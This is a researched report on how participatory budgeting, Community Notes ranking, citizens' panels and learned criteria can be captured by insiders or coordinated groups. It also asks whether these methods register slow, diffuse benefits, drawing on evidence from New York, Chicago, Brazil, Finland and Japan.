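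Raters could also do this without coordinating. When about 12% of them marked down every note they thought was good, the system published only unhelpful notes. Beyond about 12%, these raters shifted the consensus, so the filter that removes dissenting raters no longer caught them.

About 1.3 million people have rated notes on X, so 12% would be roughly 156,000. A campaign of that size would be hard to organise or hide. But the simulation scattered its bad raters at random, and a real group could concentrate on the few notes it cared about. In a grant fund with 200 raters, 12% would be only 24 people, few enough to recruit from one large family and its friends.

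The system also made many mistakes even when raters were honest. It left more than 40% of helpful notes unpublished in every scenario with a realistic number of ratings per note. In a smaller test in which everyone rated every note, it left only 1.3% unpublished, which suggests that sparse ratings cause much of the problem. All these results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how people rate.

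Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that 20% of raters supplied about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters were more politically polarised than the rest. When they reran the algorithm without the ten most active raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes (3%) no longer qualified for display. Without the 10,000 most active, or about 0.8% of all raters, the list of notes labelled "not helpful" overlapped with the original by only 69%.

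These people clearly have a lot of influence, but the test doesn't show that they misuse it. The formula penalises large values, so removing ratings tends to pull a note's score towards zero, and some notes would have lost their place no matter whose ratings the researchers removed. Removing the same number of ratings at random would show how much of the effect is due to the most active raters in particular. The researchers also let the algorithm rescore old notes, whereas X normally fixes a note's status after two weeks.

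*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that 30.2% of 43,782 notes displayed on X later disappeared. Once a note appeared, raters who usually agreed with its writer became more supportive, and those who usually disagreed became more critical. This split was widest for the notes that disappeared. Notes about politics or health, and notes on posts by prominent accounts, were the most likely to disappear.

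When Chuai and colleagues excluded the ratings opponents gave after a note appeared, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose. They see this as a sign that biased or strategic rating brought the notes down. But a bridging score is supposed to fall when opponents object, so excluding their objections would raise it even if the objections were fair. Opponents also became more critical of notes citing high-quality sources, which is better evidence of bias. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't separate organised manipulation from individual bias or ordinary partisan disagreement.

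### Patronage in New York

Participatory budgeting raises a different suspicion, that politicians use the vote to win favour while keeping control of the money. In New York, each council member has $5 million a year to spend on capital projects in their district. Members who take part put between 20% and 50% of this to a vote.

Calabrese, Williams and Gupta, in *Does Participatory Budgeting Alter Public Spending?*, found that districts using participatory budgeting funded more projects at a smaller average cost, but didn't shift spending between policy areas, such as from parks to health. This pattern fits patronage, in which politicians spread benefits widely to please as many groups as possible. Calabrese and colleagues also accept a more innocent explanation. Members typically set aside $1 million for the vote, so residents have to choose small projects if they want more than one or two.

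Hagelskamp and Schleifer, in *Shifting Priorities*, reached a different conclusion from spending records for 2009–2018. These are the average yearly changes they associate with a district's adoption of participatory budgeting:

| Spending area | Approximate change per district |
|---|---|
| Schools | +$300,000 |
| Public housing | +$250,000 |
| Streets and traffic | +$100,000 |
| Housing preservation and development | −$200,000 |
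| Parks and recreation | −$350,000 |

The two housing categories help explain the disagreement. Public housing serves the poorest New Yorkers, while preservation and development provides affordable housing for people on low to middle incomes. Calabrese and colleagues combined the two, so a gain of $250,000 in one and a loss of $200,000 in the other would have looked like almost no change. Hagelskamp and Schleifer also had an extra year of data.

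The finer categories give good evidence that spending did shift. But the shift could still involve patronage, since a member might give more to schools to win favour with parents if parents vote in large numbers. Members also decide how to spend the rest of their $5 million after seeing the vote. In interviews, some said they had funded additional projects from the ballot, while others said they had used the money to counterbalance residents' choices. If residents put $1 million into schools and the member then cuts $1 million of school projects from the other $4 million, the vote has changed which schools benefit but not how much schools receive. Residents would notice this only if they could see how the whole $5 million was spent.

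Two studies of participatory budgeting leave open whether the money met the greatest needs. *Does Participatory Budgeting Change the Share of Public Funding* (Shybalkina and Bifulco, 2019) found that funding increased for neighbourhoods in the second-lowest income group. *The impact of pork-barrel capital funding in schools* (Rothbart, Schwegman and Shybalkina, 2021) found that winning a vote brought schools more capital money, but found no evidence that it improved their finances or performance. Those outcomes are a limited test of whether the money was well spent, because a new gym may be worth having even if test scores stay the same.

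### Turnout in Chicago's 49th ward

In 2012, 1,324 people voted in the 49th ward, about 3% of those eligible. Stewart and colleagues compared the 479 who completed a survey with the ward's population.

| | Survey respondents | Ward population |
|---|---|---|
| White | 70% | 37% |
| Black | 6% | 28% |
| Hispanic | 4.5% | 24% |
| Homeowners | about 75% | 30% |

The alderman's office disputed the figures because only some voters had taken the survey. Nonresponse could explain part of the gap, but Black residents could have made up 28% of all voters only if they were about 40% of those who skipped the survey.

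Evidence from the rest of Chicago is mixed. Great Cities Institute's *Building a People's Budget* (2014) concluded that participation by people of colour and other under-represented groups tended to be similar to that in local elections, and was better in some wards. But Pape and Lim's *Beyond the “Usual Suspects”?* found that participatory budgeting voters were more often white, college educated and well off than even politically active Chicagoans.

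Organisers can change who votes by choosing where to look for voters. Another edition of the same evaluation, Great Cities Institute's *Building a People's Budget* (2013), describes assemblies that organisers held in schools during school hours. People under 18 made up about 30% of voters in the 22nd ward and 10% in the 49th. The assemblies brought in residents who can't vote in ordinary elections, but an organiser who wanted more school projects to win could have used the same method.

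An unrepresentative group of voters doesn't necessarily favour its own areas. Stewart and colleagues found no clear tendency for projects to go to the ward's richer areas, but some areas got gardens, dog parks and playgrounds while others got only road and sidewalk repairs, bike lanes and bike racks. *Who is Interested in Participating in Participatory Budgeting?* (2023) also suggests that unequal interest in taking part may not radically change the resulting policies. *Following the Money* (Modak, 2026), a study of Chicago's spending from 2023 to 2025, found that richer areas received slightly more of the aldermen's money whether or not residents had voted on it. Participatory budgeting spread the money over more places, particularly in poorer areas, where it may have left each place with too little.

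Some critics considered the 49th ward's process a re-election strategy. Alderman Joe Moore won under 52% of the vote in 2007, before he introduced the process, and won the next election by 45 percentage points. Moore may simply have become more popular by giving residents something they wanted. The critics would have a stronger case if Moore had steered the choice of projects to help supporters, but the election results can't show whether he did.

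### The sponsor's hold on a panel

A lottery makes it hard for outsiders to pack a panel. Suppose a developer's allies make up 10% of the volunteers for a panel of 38. On average they would win about four seats, and their chance of winning ten or more would be about 1 in 300. The developer would do better to lobby or bribe members after the draw. The organisation that commissions the panel can influence the outcome more easily, because it usually chooses the experts, writes the question and decides what to do with the answer.

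In the earlier example of a town choosing between embankments and a flood meadow, a council that wanted embankments could invite three engineers who build them and nobody who studies the river downstream. Even if everything the engineers said were true, members would learn a lot about protecting the town and little about the village, and would probably set their weights accordingly. A question such as "How should the town protect its homes?" would leave out the village even before the experts spoke.

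The council can also adopt only the criteria it likes. Suppose the panel gives 40% of the weight to protecting the town, 40% to protecting the village and 20% to low cost. The council drops the village criterion and scales the other two weights up to two-thirds and one-third.

| | Town (40%) | Village (40%) | Low cost (20%) | Total, panel's weights | Total, village dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
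| Embankments | 90 | 10 | 60 | 52 | 80 |
| Flood meadow | 60 | 90 | 40 | 68 | 53 |

The council's version of the panel's criteria changes the winner from the meadow to the embankments. Yet the council could truthfully say it had adopted two of the panel's three criteria and kept their relative weights. The French government kept a much smaller share of its climate convention's proposals intact, but the public could see this because the proposals were on record. A panel should therefore publish its complete criteria and weights before its sponsor responds, which costs almost nothing.

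Other protections have drawbacks. Opposing groups could each nominate some of the experts, and the organisers could publish who nominated whom, but this would lengthen the hearings and favour groups organised enough to nominate someone. Keeping members' names secret until they finish would make them harder to bribe, but would also prevent the public from checking for conflicts of interest.

### Strategic judgments and the training pool

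When a model learns criteria from people's judgments, people who know this have a reason to judge strategically. They may exaggerate to pull the model towards their own view, as reviewers can when a method averages their scores. They may also hide their views to protect their standing.

Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for the second kind of behaviour on Community Notes. In September 2022, contributors began to have to earn the right to write notes by agreeing with the final results. After that, the share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and the raters who stayed on that side moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their actual ratings and the ratings their viewpoints predicted fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial subjects also received relatively fewer notes.

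This shift is consistent with people starting to rate to match the majority. However, Twitter changed owners that October and the programme was expanding, so the new rule may not explain the whole shift. A model trained on the later ratings would find more agreement than existed, even if nobody had tampered with it.

Whoever assembles the training data has more direct control. Suppose 60 of 100 judges weight the need criterion at 70% and the other 40 weight it at 30%, so the average is 54%. The operator removes 30 of the 40 as "unreliable" because they often disagree with the majority. The average rises to 64%, though nobody has changed their mind. If the operator repeats the check against the new average, the remaining ten will look even less reliable. An operator might do this in good faith to clean up the data. The Community Writer's filters carry a similar risk.

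Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more influence to people whose ratings are predictable once a model has accounted for their viewpoint and usual leniency. In their tests, this also improved predictions of new ratings. This weighting would protect honest dissenters, but a faction that coordinates its ratings can be predictable too, so a fund would still need a way to detect coordination.

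### Who can capture what

Insiders need fewer resources than outsiders to capture any of the four approaches. The resource estimates below are rough judgments, except the one for Community Notes.

| Approach | Who is best placed to capture it | Cost to them | How visible it would be | A defence and its price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging-based ranking | Coordinated raters, or the operator who sets the thresholds | About $30 a note before safeguards; almost nothing for the operator | Low at first; analysts may find patterns later if the ratings are public | Checking scores against solicited ratings, which may delay or hide good notes |
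| Participatory budgeting | Groups with ready-made voters, or officials who screen and deliver projects | Time and organisation for groups; little for officials | High for a turnout drive, low for unexplained rejections | Publishing reasons for every rejection, which takes staff time and slows the ballot |
| Citizens' panels | The sponsor | Little beyond the cost of the panel | Low for the choice of experts; high for ignored advice if the panel has published it | Letting opposing groups nominate experts, which lengthens the hearings |
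| Learned criteria | Whoever holds the training data, or judges who score strategically | Almost nothing for the data holder; coordination for judges | Very low unless outsiders can retrain the model | Publishing the data and code, which may expose judges' views and help applicants tailor their proposals |

Publication is the main protection against insiders, but it also gives outsiders information they can use to manipulate the process. X therefore delays publication by 48 hours, and a much longer delay would prevent researchers from spotting an attack in time to matter. A grant fund that decides once a year has more freedom. It can publish its criteria in advance, keep individual scores private until it has chosen the winners, and then release enough anonymised data for anyone to recalculate the result. It can also wait several weeks for a random sample of residents to check the leading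 projects, a delay that would make most notes on a viral post useless.

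## Whether ratings and votes register slow, diffuse benefits

A valuable project can lose even when nobody has captured the process. Suppose a town can afford either a wetland that reduces flooding or a sports court. The wetland takes ten years to mature, then saves 1,000 people a little money every year. The court gives 50 regular players a lot of enjoyment until its surface wears out.

| | Wetland | Sports court |
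|---|---|---|
| People who benefit | 1,000 | 50 |
| Benefit per person per year | 10 | 1,000 |
| Years in which the benefit arrives | 11–40 | 1–5 |
| Total benefit | 300,000 | 250,000 |
| Total, discounted at 5% a year | about 94,000 | about 216,000 |

Discounting counts a benefit for less the later it arrives. At a yearly rate r, the total is

present value = sum over years t of benefit in year t / (1 + r)^t

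At an annual discount rate of 5%, a benefit of 1,000 in year 20 counts as only 377. The wetland ranks above the other project only if the rate is below about 0.8%. Residents can at least see the discount rate and argue for a lower one.

An approval counts the same however small or delayed the benefit behind it, so counting votes isn't in itself biased against diffuse benefits. If everyone approved of every project that benefited them, the wetland would win by 1,000 votes to 50. It loses only if most of the people it would help don't vote for it.

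### Three obstacles

People may not notice the benefit. A household that saves 10 a year on flood repairs would struggle to see the saving in its accounts, and there is no saving for the first ten years. Residents voting on a proposal have to foresee the benefit, which is harder than noticing it.

Residents may notice the benefit but not attribute it to the wetland. If the streets stay dry during a storm in year 20, they may credit the new drains or assume that the storm was mild. The town then won't take the wetland's success into account when someone proposes another one.

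They may also understand the benefit and still give it little weight, sometimes with good reason. A tenant who expects to leave in three years has little to gain from the wetland, and a family with urgent needs may reasonably put those first. But the people who will live in the town in year 30 can't vote now to offset these choices.

These obstacles compound. Suppose 30% of the 1,000 people notice the benefit, 40% of those credit it to the wetland, and 30% of those care enough to vote for it. The wetland gets 36 votes and loses to the court if 45 of the 50 players vote. Doubling any one of the three percentages would give it 72 votes and a win. Better information can help residents notice the benefit and credit it to the wetland, but well-informed residents may still prefer the court.

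### Few ratings and low scores

Bridging-based ranking should suit diffuse benefits in one respect. The 1,000 people the wetland protects probably include tenants, homeowners and voters of every party, while the 50 players may all come from one neighbourhood. But people have little reason to rate a benefit they barely notice, so those who do rate the wetland may be unusual, such as birdwatchers who love it and neighbours who expect mosquitoes.

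A shortage of ratings could also lower the wetland's consensus score directly, because the Community Notes formula has a penalty that pulls scores towards zero. This is an inference from the algorithm, not a finding about real projects. Suppose a project's ratings would give it a score of g without the penalty. It has n ratings, and the average project has m. If the software averages the prediction errors over all ratings and the penalties over all projects, and the rest of the model stays fixed, the score becomes

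score = g × n / (n + 0.15m)

If g were 0.5 for both projects, a court with the average number of ratings would score 0.43, and a wetland with a tenth as many would score 0.20. Only the court would pass X's threshold of 0.40, although the raters liked both equally.

The size of the effect depends on how the software counts the penalty. Selvam and colleagues' formula includes the penalty once for every rating. Read literally, this makes the number of ratings cancel out, so having few would not lower the wetland's score. If the penalty appeared once per project without any averaging, a project with five ratings would keep 97% of its score. A fund that borrowed the method would need to check this detail in the code. It could avoid the problem by asking a random sample of residents to rate every project, though people who hadn't noticed the wetland's benefit might then rate it poorly.

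### A wetland on the ballot

In the earlier example of the Method of Equal Shares, 100 residents each had 1,000 to spend, and they paid for a library and a road but couldn't afford a hall. Suppose the ballot also includes a wetland that costs 30,000. Its 35 supporters are 20 northerners, 15 of whom also approved the road, and 15 southerners, 13 of whom also approved the library.

The wetland would cost each supporter 857, compared with 789 for the library and 800 for the road, so the method funds those two first. The wetland's supporters then have too little left to fund it.

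| Wetland supporters | Number | Money left per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northerners who paid for the road | 15 | 200 | 3,000 |
| Other northerners | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Southerners who paid for the library | 13 | 211 | 2,737 |
| Other southerners | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| All supporters | 35 | | 12,737 |

Broad support doesn't help the wetland much here, because most of its supporters have already spent their money on a project closer to home. A completion rule could still fund it. The library and the road leave 30,000 unspent, exactly the wetland's price, and the greedy rule would spend it on the wetland because the hall costs more than that. Add-one would also fund the wetland once each resident's virtual share reached about 1,493. If the wetland cost 31,000, neither rule could fund it. Using the greedy rule from the start would leave no money for the wetland at either price.

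The type of ballot also affects how much support projects with diffuse benefits receive. On an approval ballot, a vote for the wetland counts as much as a vote for the library, even if the voter expects far less from the wetland. If residents distributed points instead, as they did in Aarau, many might give the wetland only one or two. Projects with diffuse benefits therefore do better with approval ballots, but these ballots also don't record how strongly people feel about a project they badly need.

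### Benefits that nobody scored

A model that learns criteria from past judgments can't give weight to a benefit that nobody scored. Suppose a fund's form has scores for attendance and cost, and a wetland and a street fair both received 3 on each. The judges gave the wetland 5 overall because they considered flood protection, and gave the fair 3. The model has to predict the same overall score for both, so it predicts 4 and treats the difference as noise. More judgments on the same form would not reveal how much the judges care about flood protection.

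Adding a column for flood protection would solve this for future rounds, and judges could score old projects on it too. But if a fund is less than ten years old, none of its wetlands has delivered its benefits yet. The judges know from experience what a sports court does, but they have only forecasts for the wetland. If they discount those forecasts out of uncertainty, the model will learn a low weight that appears to be the community's preference. A citizens' panel can hear the forecasts from experts, but its members may discount them for the same reason.

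### Rules that exclude slow projects

Some slow projects never reach the voters. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, residents decide each year how to spend about $1 million of the city's budget. The rules (City of Cambridge, 2026) allow capital projects, such as playgrounds, if they are a one-time expense on city-owned property, and operating projects, such as services with paid staff, for up to three years. No project may cost more than $1 million, and city staff check the need, impact and feasibility of each one before the vote.

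The three-year limit applies only to how long a project can spend money, so its benefits can last longer. A wetland that the city could dig once on its own land would be eligible, whereas a ten-year programme of visits to new parents would not. Organisers could propose the programme three years at a time, but they would have to win new votes before most of the results existed.

The other rules could still keep the wetland off the ballot. The best site may be a farm upstream, which the city doesn't own. Volunteers have about three months to turn residents' ideas into proposals, too little time to observe how a river changes over a year. The cost cap also excludes large works such as a new sewer network. Even if the wetland won, the city would have to maintain it for decades from other funds.

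Cambridge's vote in March 2026 suggests that residents will support green projects that do reach the ballot. Each of the 10,172 voters could choose up to five of 20 projects, and the city funded the top nine.

| Project | Cost | Votes | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing Sidewalks, Saving Trees | $100,000 | 5,057 | 1 |
| Rain and Pollinator Gardens | $100,000 | 3,621 | 5 |
| Basketball Court Upgrades | $250,000 | 2,525 | 9 |
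| Planters for Sidewalk Trees | $75,000 | 1,711 | 13 (not funded) |

Rain gardens, which are planted hollows that soak up storm water, received over 1,000 more votes than the basketball courts. Each resident had five choices and could support both, which probably helped. But the result doesn't show that voters were thinking about the distant future, because the winning tree project also repaired sidewalks, and gardens look attractive within a season or two.

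### Sewers and infant deaths in Brazil

Brazil provides stronger evidence that residents can direct money to slow, diffuse benefits. Many cities there used participatory budgeting to extend sewers and health services. Sewer networks take years to build. They can reduce infant deaths, but a fall of one death per 1,000 infants is too small for any one family to notice.

An early study, Boulding and Wampler's *Voice, Votes, and Resources* (2010), compared Brazil's 220 largest cities and found that those with participatory budgeting spent a slightly higher share of their budgets on health and education. There was little sign that this improved people's lives, apart from a small fall in poverty reported in the University of Colorado's *Participatory budgeting no ‘magic bullet,’ study finds* (2010). The data ended in 2000, when most of the programmes were still young.

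Gonçalves (2013), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, followed 3,650 areas from 1990 to 2004, of which 228 adopted the process at some point. The model is

outcome = area effect + year effect + b × participatory budgeting + other factors

The area effect accounts for lasting differences between places, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected the whole country. The other factors include the mayor's party, the size of the budget and separate trends for each state. The main estimate is b, the change associated with the process after adjusting for these effects and factors.

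Areas that adopted participatory budgeting were already richer, more urban and better educated, so simply comparing them with other areas could mislead. Gonçalves repeated the analysis, first comparing adopters with non-adopters that had similar incomes or education levels, and then looking at adopters alone, using differences in when they started and stopped.

| Comparison | Health and sanitation's share of the budget | Infant deaths per 1,000 infants |
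|---|---|---|
| All areas | +3.3 points | about −2 |
| Adopters and areas with similar incomes | +2.0 points | about −1 |
| Adopters and areas with similar education | +1.9 points | about −1 |
| Adopters only | +1.2 points | about −1 |

The spending estimate falls by almost two-thirds between the first comparison and the last, which suggests that much of the initial gap came from differences between the places. The mortality estimates in the three narrower comparisons are only weakly significant, so one fewer death per 1,000 is a safer estimate than two. That would still be about 5% of the 1990 rate. The process had no significant effect on total spending per person.

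The spending category also usually includes street paving, because cities often pave a street when they lay a sewer. Some of the increase may therefore have gone to paving, but some seems to have gone to sewers. Between 1991 and 2000, adopting areas extended their lead in the share of households with a sewer connection, while their lead on most other social measures narrowed.

Touchton and Wampler (2014), in *Improving Social Well-Being Through New Democratic Institutions*, studied 253 cities with at least 100,000 residents from 1989 to 2008. They matched observations of cities that used participatory budgeting with observations of cities that didn't but were similar in population, wealth, politics and region. Participatory budgeting was associated with 6% more spending per person on health and sanitation and 11% lower infant mortality.

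The differences were larger where the process had lasted longer. Cities that had used it for at least eight years spent an estimated 23% more than cities without it, and their infant mortality was 19% lower than in cities that had used it for less than four years. Those newer adopters did not spend significantly more or less than cities that had never adopted the process. Such a delay could explain why Boulding and Wampler found so little in the earlier data.

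However, cities that keep a programme for eight years may differ from those that drop it. *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* finds that cities with larger budgets per resident and a higher share of spending on investment were more likely to continue. Touchton and Wampler control for the size of the budget, but well-run cities might both keep the process and reduce infant deaths for other reasons. Their models also group cities by when they adopted the process, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a long programme from that of an early start.

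Politics could be another hidden cause, since the left-wing Workers' Party promoted the process and favoured spending on the poor. Touchton and Wampler's estimates of infant deaths per 1,000 births suggest that the party doesn't explain the whole difference.

| | With participatory budgeting | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' Party mayor | 23 | 27 |
| Other mayor | 26 | 29 |

During the same period, a constitutional amendment set minimum levels of health spending for Brazilian municipalities. Clarke, Rocha and Szklo (2024) found in *Does Increasing Public Spending in Health Improve Health?* that the extra money improved access to care and reduced infant mortality. This makes it more plausible that participatory budgeting saved lives by changing what cities spent money on. But the amendment is also a rival explanation, because it may have affected cities with participatory budgeting differently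 from those without it.

*Estimating the impact of participatory budget on observed outcomes* (2008) reports mixed results, including signs that health services may have worsened in cities with participatory budgeting. It suggests that interest groups may have taken over some programmes. In *Participatory budgeting and well-being*, Touchton, McNulty and Wampler (2024) find that very few large, rigorous studies have compared the effects of participatory budgeting on people's lives.

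The Brazilian studies provide good evidence that the process moved some money towards health and sanitation, and weaker evidence that this reduced infant deaths. They provide little evidence about benefits as slow as the wetland's. Touchton and Wampler chose infant mortality partly because it can change quickly, and left out educational outcomes because most programmes were too young to have affected them. Sinervo, Bartocci and colleagues write in *Toward sustainable governance with participatory budgeting* that researchers have rarely studied whether participatory budgeting improves environmental or social sustainability.

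### Why Brazilian cities could fund sewers

In the early 1990s, fewer than 20% of Brazilian households were connected to the public sewer network. A new sewer removed foul water from the street as soon as it opened, so residents had a reason to want one even if they didn't think about the slower, more diffuse benefit of lower infant mortality. Everyone could also see who had built it. The wetland has no such immediate, obvious benefit unless its designers add something people can enjoy early, such as a path or a place to watch birds.

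Gonçalves raises the possibility that residents favoured visible works because they could easily check whether the city had delivered them. If so, they might have neglected equally valuable benefits that were harder to see.

Brazilian cities also had the money and legal powers to build large works. Touchton and Wampler report that programmes covered between 10% and 100% of a city's capital spending, and could exceed 15% of its whole budget. With sustained investment, Porto Alegre raised the share of households with water services from 80% to 98% between 1989 and 1996, and the share of people served by sewers from 46% to 85%, according to World Bank figures cited by Gonçalves. Most later programmes elsewhere offer small sums for one-off projects, and many cities don't control their own health or water services.

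The rules also helped. Assemblies in Porto Alegre could make basic sanitation a general priority, so the city could extend the network over several years, whereas a ballot of separate projects requires a new decision each time. Like Porto Alegre, many programmes also gave poorer neighbourhoods more money per resident. Wampler, Touchton and Kumar (2021), in *How Participatory Budgeting Can Improve Governance and Well-Being*, report that Brazilian cities with such rules have lower infant mortality than comparable cities without them.

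Brazil's later experience suggests that money matters a great deal. New fiscal laws around 2000 limited what cities could borrow and spend, and *Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* cites research showing a 21.7% fall in municipal investment between 1998 and 2004. Interviews with party leaders and officials indicated that cities could fully deliver only simple works, such as paved streets and sidewalks. Projects that required the city to acquire land or find outside funding took longer than a mayor's term. Many cities then abandoned participatory budgeting, and even re-elected mayors who had used it in their first term were more likely to drop it than keep it.

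## Deliberation about the future and payment after the fact

Unlike a new sewer, the wetland shows few early signs of its benefits. A community can ask people to consider those who will benefit later before judging the wetland, or wait and judge it once the benefits have appeared.

### Why deliberation might lengthen people's horizons

Public discussion can push people to consider later generations even if they mainly want to win the argument, according to MacKenzie (2013), in *Future Publics*. The reasoning has five steps:

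1. In a discussion among equals, people have to give reasons that others could accept. "It suits me" will persuade hardly anyone.
2. A proposal that helps people now at the expense of later generations is open to the same objection.
3. A varied group will probably include someone who raises this objection, either from real concern or because it helps their side.
4. The others then have to answer it on its merits. Even if they show that the speaker is insincere, they haven't shown that the harm is acceptable.
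5. People who expect the objection will prepare arguments that take later generations into account, and some will come to believe those arguments.

An angler who wants the wetland for its fish could talk about the town's grandchildren, and the sports court's supporters would then have to explain why floods in year 30 don't matter. MacKenzie argues that this tactic works because most people see future generations as innocent and vulnerable.

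MacKenzie accepts that the argument fails if people don't know about a decision's long-term effects, or if everyone alive has the same interest in ignoring them. MacKenzie thinks both cases are rare, because the long-term effects of debt and climate change are well known and people today have differing interests in most such issues. This is less reassuring for a small fund, because if nobody in the town gains from the wetland soon, nobody has a selfish reason to speak for it. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, adds that claims on behalf of future people are unlikely to have much influence when they go against the interests of most participants, who may reinforce each other's bias towards the present.

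### The Satakunta experiment

In 2020, a citizens' assembly in Satakunta, a region in south-west Finland, helped prepare a regional strategy for 2050. The assembly met online for four hours, and 55 people took part in ten small groups. *For the Sake of the Future* reports an experiment that researchers ran during the assembly.

The researchers randomly assigned half of the groups to an exercise in "mental time travel". Before the discussion, members of these groups heard recorded instructions to picture their home surroundings in 2050, imagining that they themselves had not aged. They wrote down their thoughts, then considered what the people of 2050 would want the people of 2020 to do. The other groups deliberated without the exercise. Everyone answered the same questions before and after the event.

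Participants rated whose perspective should guide the region's planning, from 0 for current inhabitants to 10 for future ones. The average rating rose from 5.74 to 6.55. It rose in both sets of groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Participants also became slightly more willing to accept higher taxes or a lower standard of living for later generations, but this change was significant only when the researchers analyzed all the participants together.

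Participants also answered a more concrete question, choosing between three flood policies that would each prevent 30 destructive floods. One would prevent 20 in this generation and 10 in the next, another would do the reverse, and the third would prevent all 30 in the next generation. Neither set of groups changed its answers to this question significantly, though support for protecting the next generation fell slightly in the groups that only deliberated.

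A reviewer of the first draft objected that the effects were very small and that the paper overstated them. Only two of eight survey items had changed significantly, which could easily happen by chance with so many tests. The reviewer also suggested that one person changing their answer might explain a five-percentage-point shift on one item. With 55 respondents, one person can move the average by less than two points, but three could have caused the shift. The researchers agreed that their summary had overstated the findings.

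Every participant deliberated, so the study also lacked a comparison group that had no discussion. Some of the rise from 5.74 to 6.55 could come from the background document participants received, or from a wish to give a suitable answer at an event about 2050. The comparison between the two sets of groups is more reliable, and it gives little reason to think the time-travel exercise added much.

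Other studies have found similarly mixed results. In *Paying for the future* (2021), a larger experiment, MacKenzie and Caluwaerts found that deliberation increased support for climate policies, including higher petrol taxes. Vermassen and Caluwaerts reviewed the literature in *Does democratic deliberation lead to more long-termism?* and concluded that deliberation is better at promoting future-oriented perspectives than future-oriented outcomes. They also found that existing studies don't explain how deliberation would produce such outcomes. MacKenzie's five steps are therefore plausible, but researchers have yet to test them one by one.

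### Giving future people a spokesperson

In Satakunta, participants only had to keep future people in mind. Future Design, a research programme that began in Japan in 2012, asks some participants to speak for those people. *Future Design* (Saijo, 2018) describes the programme's first major experiment, which Kamijo and colleagues ran with students in 2014 and published in 2017.

Students in groups of three had ten minutes to choose between sharing $36 and sharing $27. If they took the larger sum, both options shrank by $9 for the next group. Five successive groups that all took the larger sum would receive $36, $27, $18, $9 and nothing, while five that all took the smaller sum would receive $27 each. In some groups, one member had to negotiate on behalf of future groups, although that member's pay still depended on what the current group took.

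Other researchers repeated the experiment with residents of two places in Bangladesh. The table shows the share of groups that chose the smaller, sustainable sum.

| Place | Nobody speaks for later groups | One member speaks for them |
|---|---|---|
| Kochi, Japan (students) | 28% | 60% |
| Bogra, Bangladesh (rural) | 74% | 86% |
| Dhaka, Bangladesh (megacity) | 31% | 29% |

In Kochi, the spokespeople seem to have persuaded others. In their groups, 54% of the other members ended up favouring the smaller sum, compared with 28% of students in groups without a spokesperson. But the 60 group decisions came from only 12 chains, and each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen, so they provide less evidence than 60 independent decisions would. The later groups were also real students waiting nearby for their turn, who are much easier to care about than people born in 2060.

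The failure in Dhaka led researchers to try another procedure, in which all three members took both roles. They first chose as if they belonged to a later generation, then chose again as themselves, and settled any difference by majority vote. This time, 85% of groups took the smaller sum.

Discussion alone may do less than these exercises. Saijo cites a study in Nepal that used the same game and found that deliberation hardly affected people's choices. In another study, 155 residents of Kochi Prefecture considered policies for the area's forests. Some first looked back 30 years and wrote advice to the people of that time. This changed which policy they preferred even before they discussed it with anyone.

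Extra votes are a less promising way to represent the future. In an experiment on giving parents a second vote for each child, many participants with one vote were willing to split the money evenly with a future generation. When others received a second vote, many of those participants switched to the option that paid themselves more. They may have felt that others would now protect the future generation, or that they had to protect their own interests.

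### What happened in Yahaba

Yahaba, a Japanese town of about 28,000 people, has used Future Design for real decisions. Its officials had already been holding workshops about the water supply. Residents at first wanted lower rates but still demanded safe, good-tasting water, according to *Future Design Applied in the Town of Yahaba in Iwate Prefecture* (Yoshioka, 2019). In the workshops, they visited purification plants and tasted the water. Saijo reports that over seven years, participants came to think it unreasonable to expect such a service without paying for it.

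In late 2015 the town began five monthly workshops on its plan for 2060. Two groups of residents discussed the plan as themselves, while two others imagined travelling to 2060 and made their proposals from the perspective of that year.

The present-day groups mostly tried to fix current problems, for example by ending waiting lists for nurseries and building more care homes for the elderly. They favoured measures that worked quickly and cost today's residents little. The groups speaking for 2060 began with the town's lasting strengths and were more willing to change existing systems. The present-day groups proposed free medical care for children to encourage population growth, which the 2060 groups didn't treat as a goal in itself.

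The four groups then negotiated a joint proposal. It included more than half of the future groups' measures, according to *Significance of emerging practices adopting “Imaginary Future Generations” (Ministry of the Future)* by RIETI, a Japanese research institute. In 2019 the town set up an office to apply the method to its policies, and by September 2024 officials were considering an ordinance on it, according to Yahaba Town's *矢巾町フューチャー・デザイン条例案の検討について* (2024) ("On considering a draft Future Design ordinance for Yahaba").

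Four groups of five or six people are too few to establish that the role caused the difference in their ideas, since any two groups might have disagreed. The stronger evidence from Yahaba is that the town put the future groups' measures into a proposal and then kept using the method for years, which few one-off assemblies can match. Osaka University's *Adopting the perspective of Imaginary Future Generations (IFGs) will change the public* (2025) also reports that taking the perspective of future residents significantly changed people's views on raising water rates. Nobody can yet observe whether Yahaba's residents will be better off in 2060.

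### When officials make the final decision

A panel that thinks further ahead achieves little if officials ignore it. Climate assemblies are a good test because climate policy has costs now and benefits much later. In *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, Pfeffer (2026) compared government policy with nearly 490 recommendations from six assemblies in western Europe, five national and one for Berlin. About two-thirds were more ambitious than existing policy, about a quarter were roughly equal to it, and only one recommendation was less ambitious.

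These figures don't prove that deliberation made people more patient. The organisers had asked members for ways to tackle climate change, and people given that task are unlikely to propose doing less. The French assembly also left out a carbon tax, which would have been effective but contentious.

Pfeffer and colleagues then asked whether each recommendation had changed what a government did. Using more than 400 documents and 76 interviews and surveys, they compared what happened with what would probably have happened without the assembly. In France, about one recommendation in three had some effect, often after the government had weakened it. Three assemblies had no effect, and the other two had very little. About 60% of the recommendations that had no effect failed because governments or parliaments ignored or rejected them, and the rest because they added little to existing plans.

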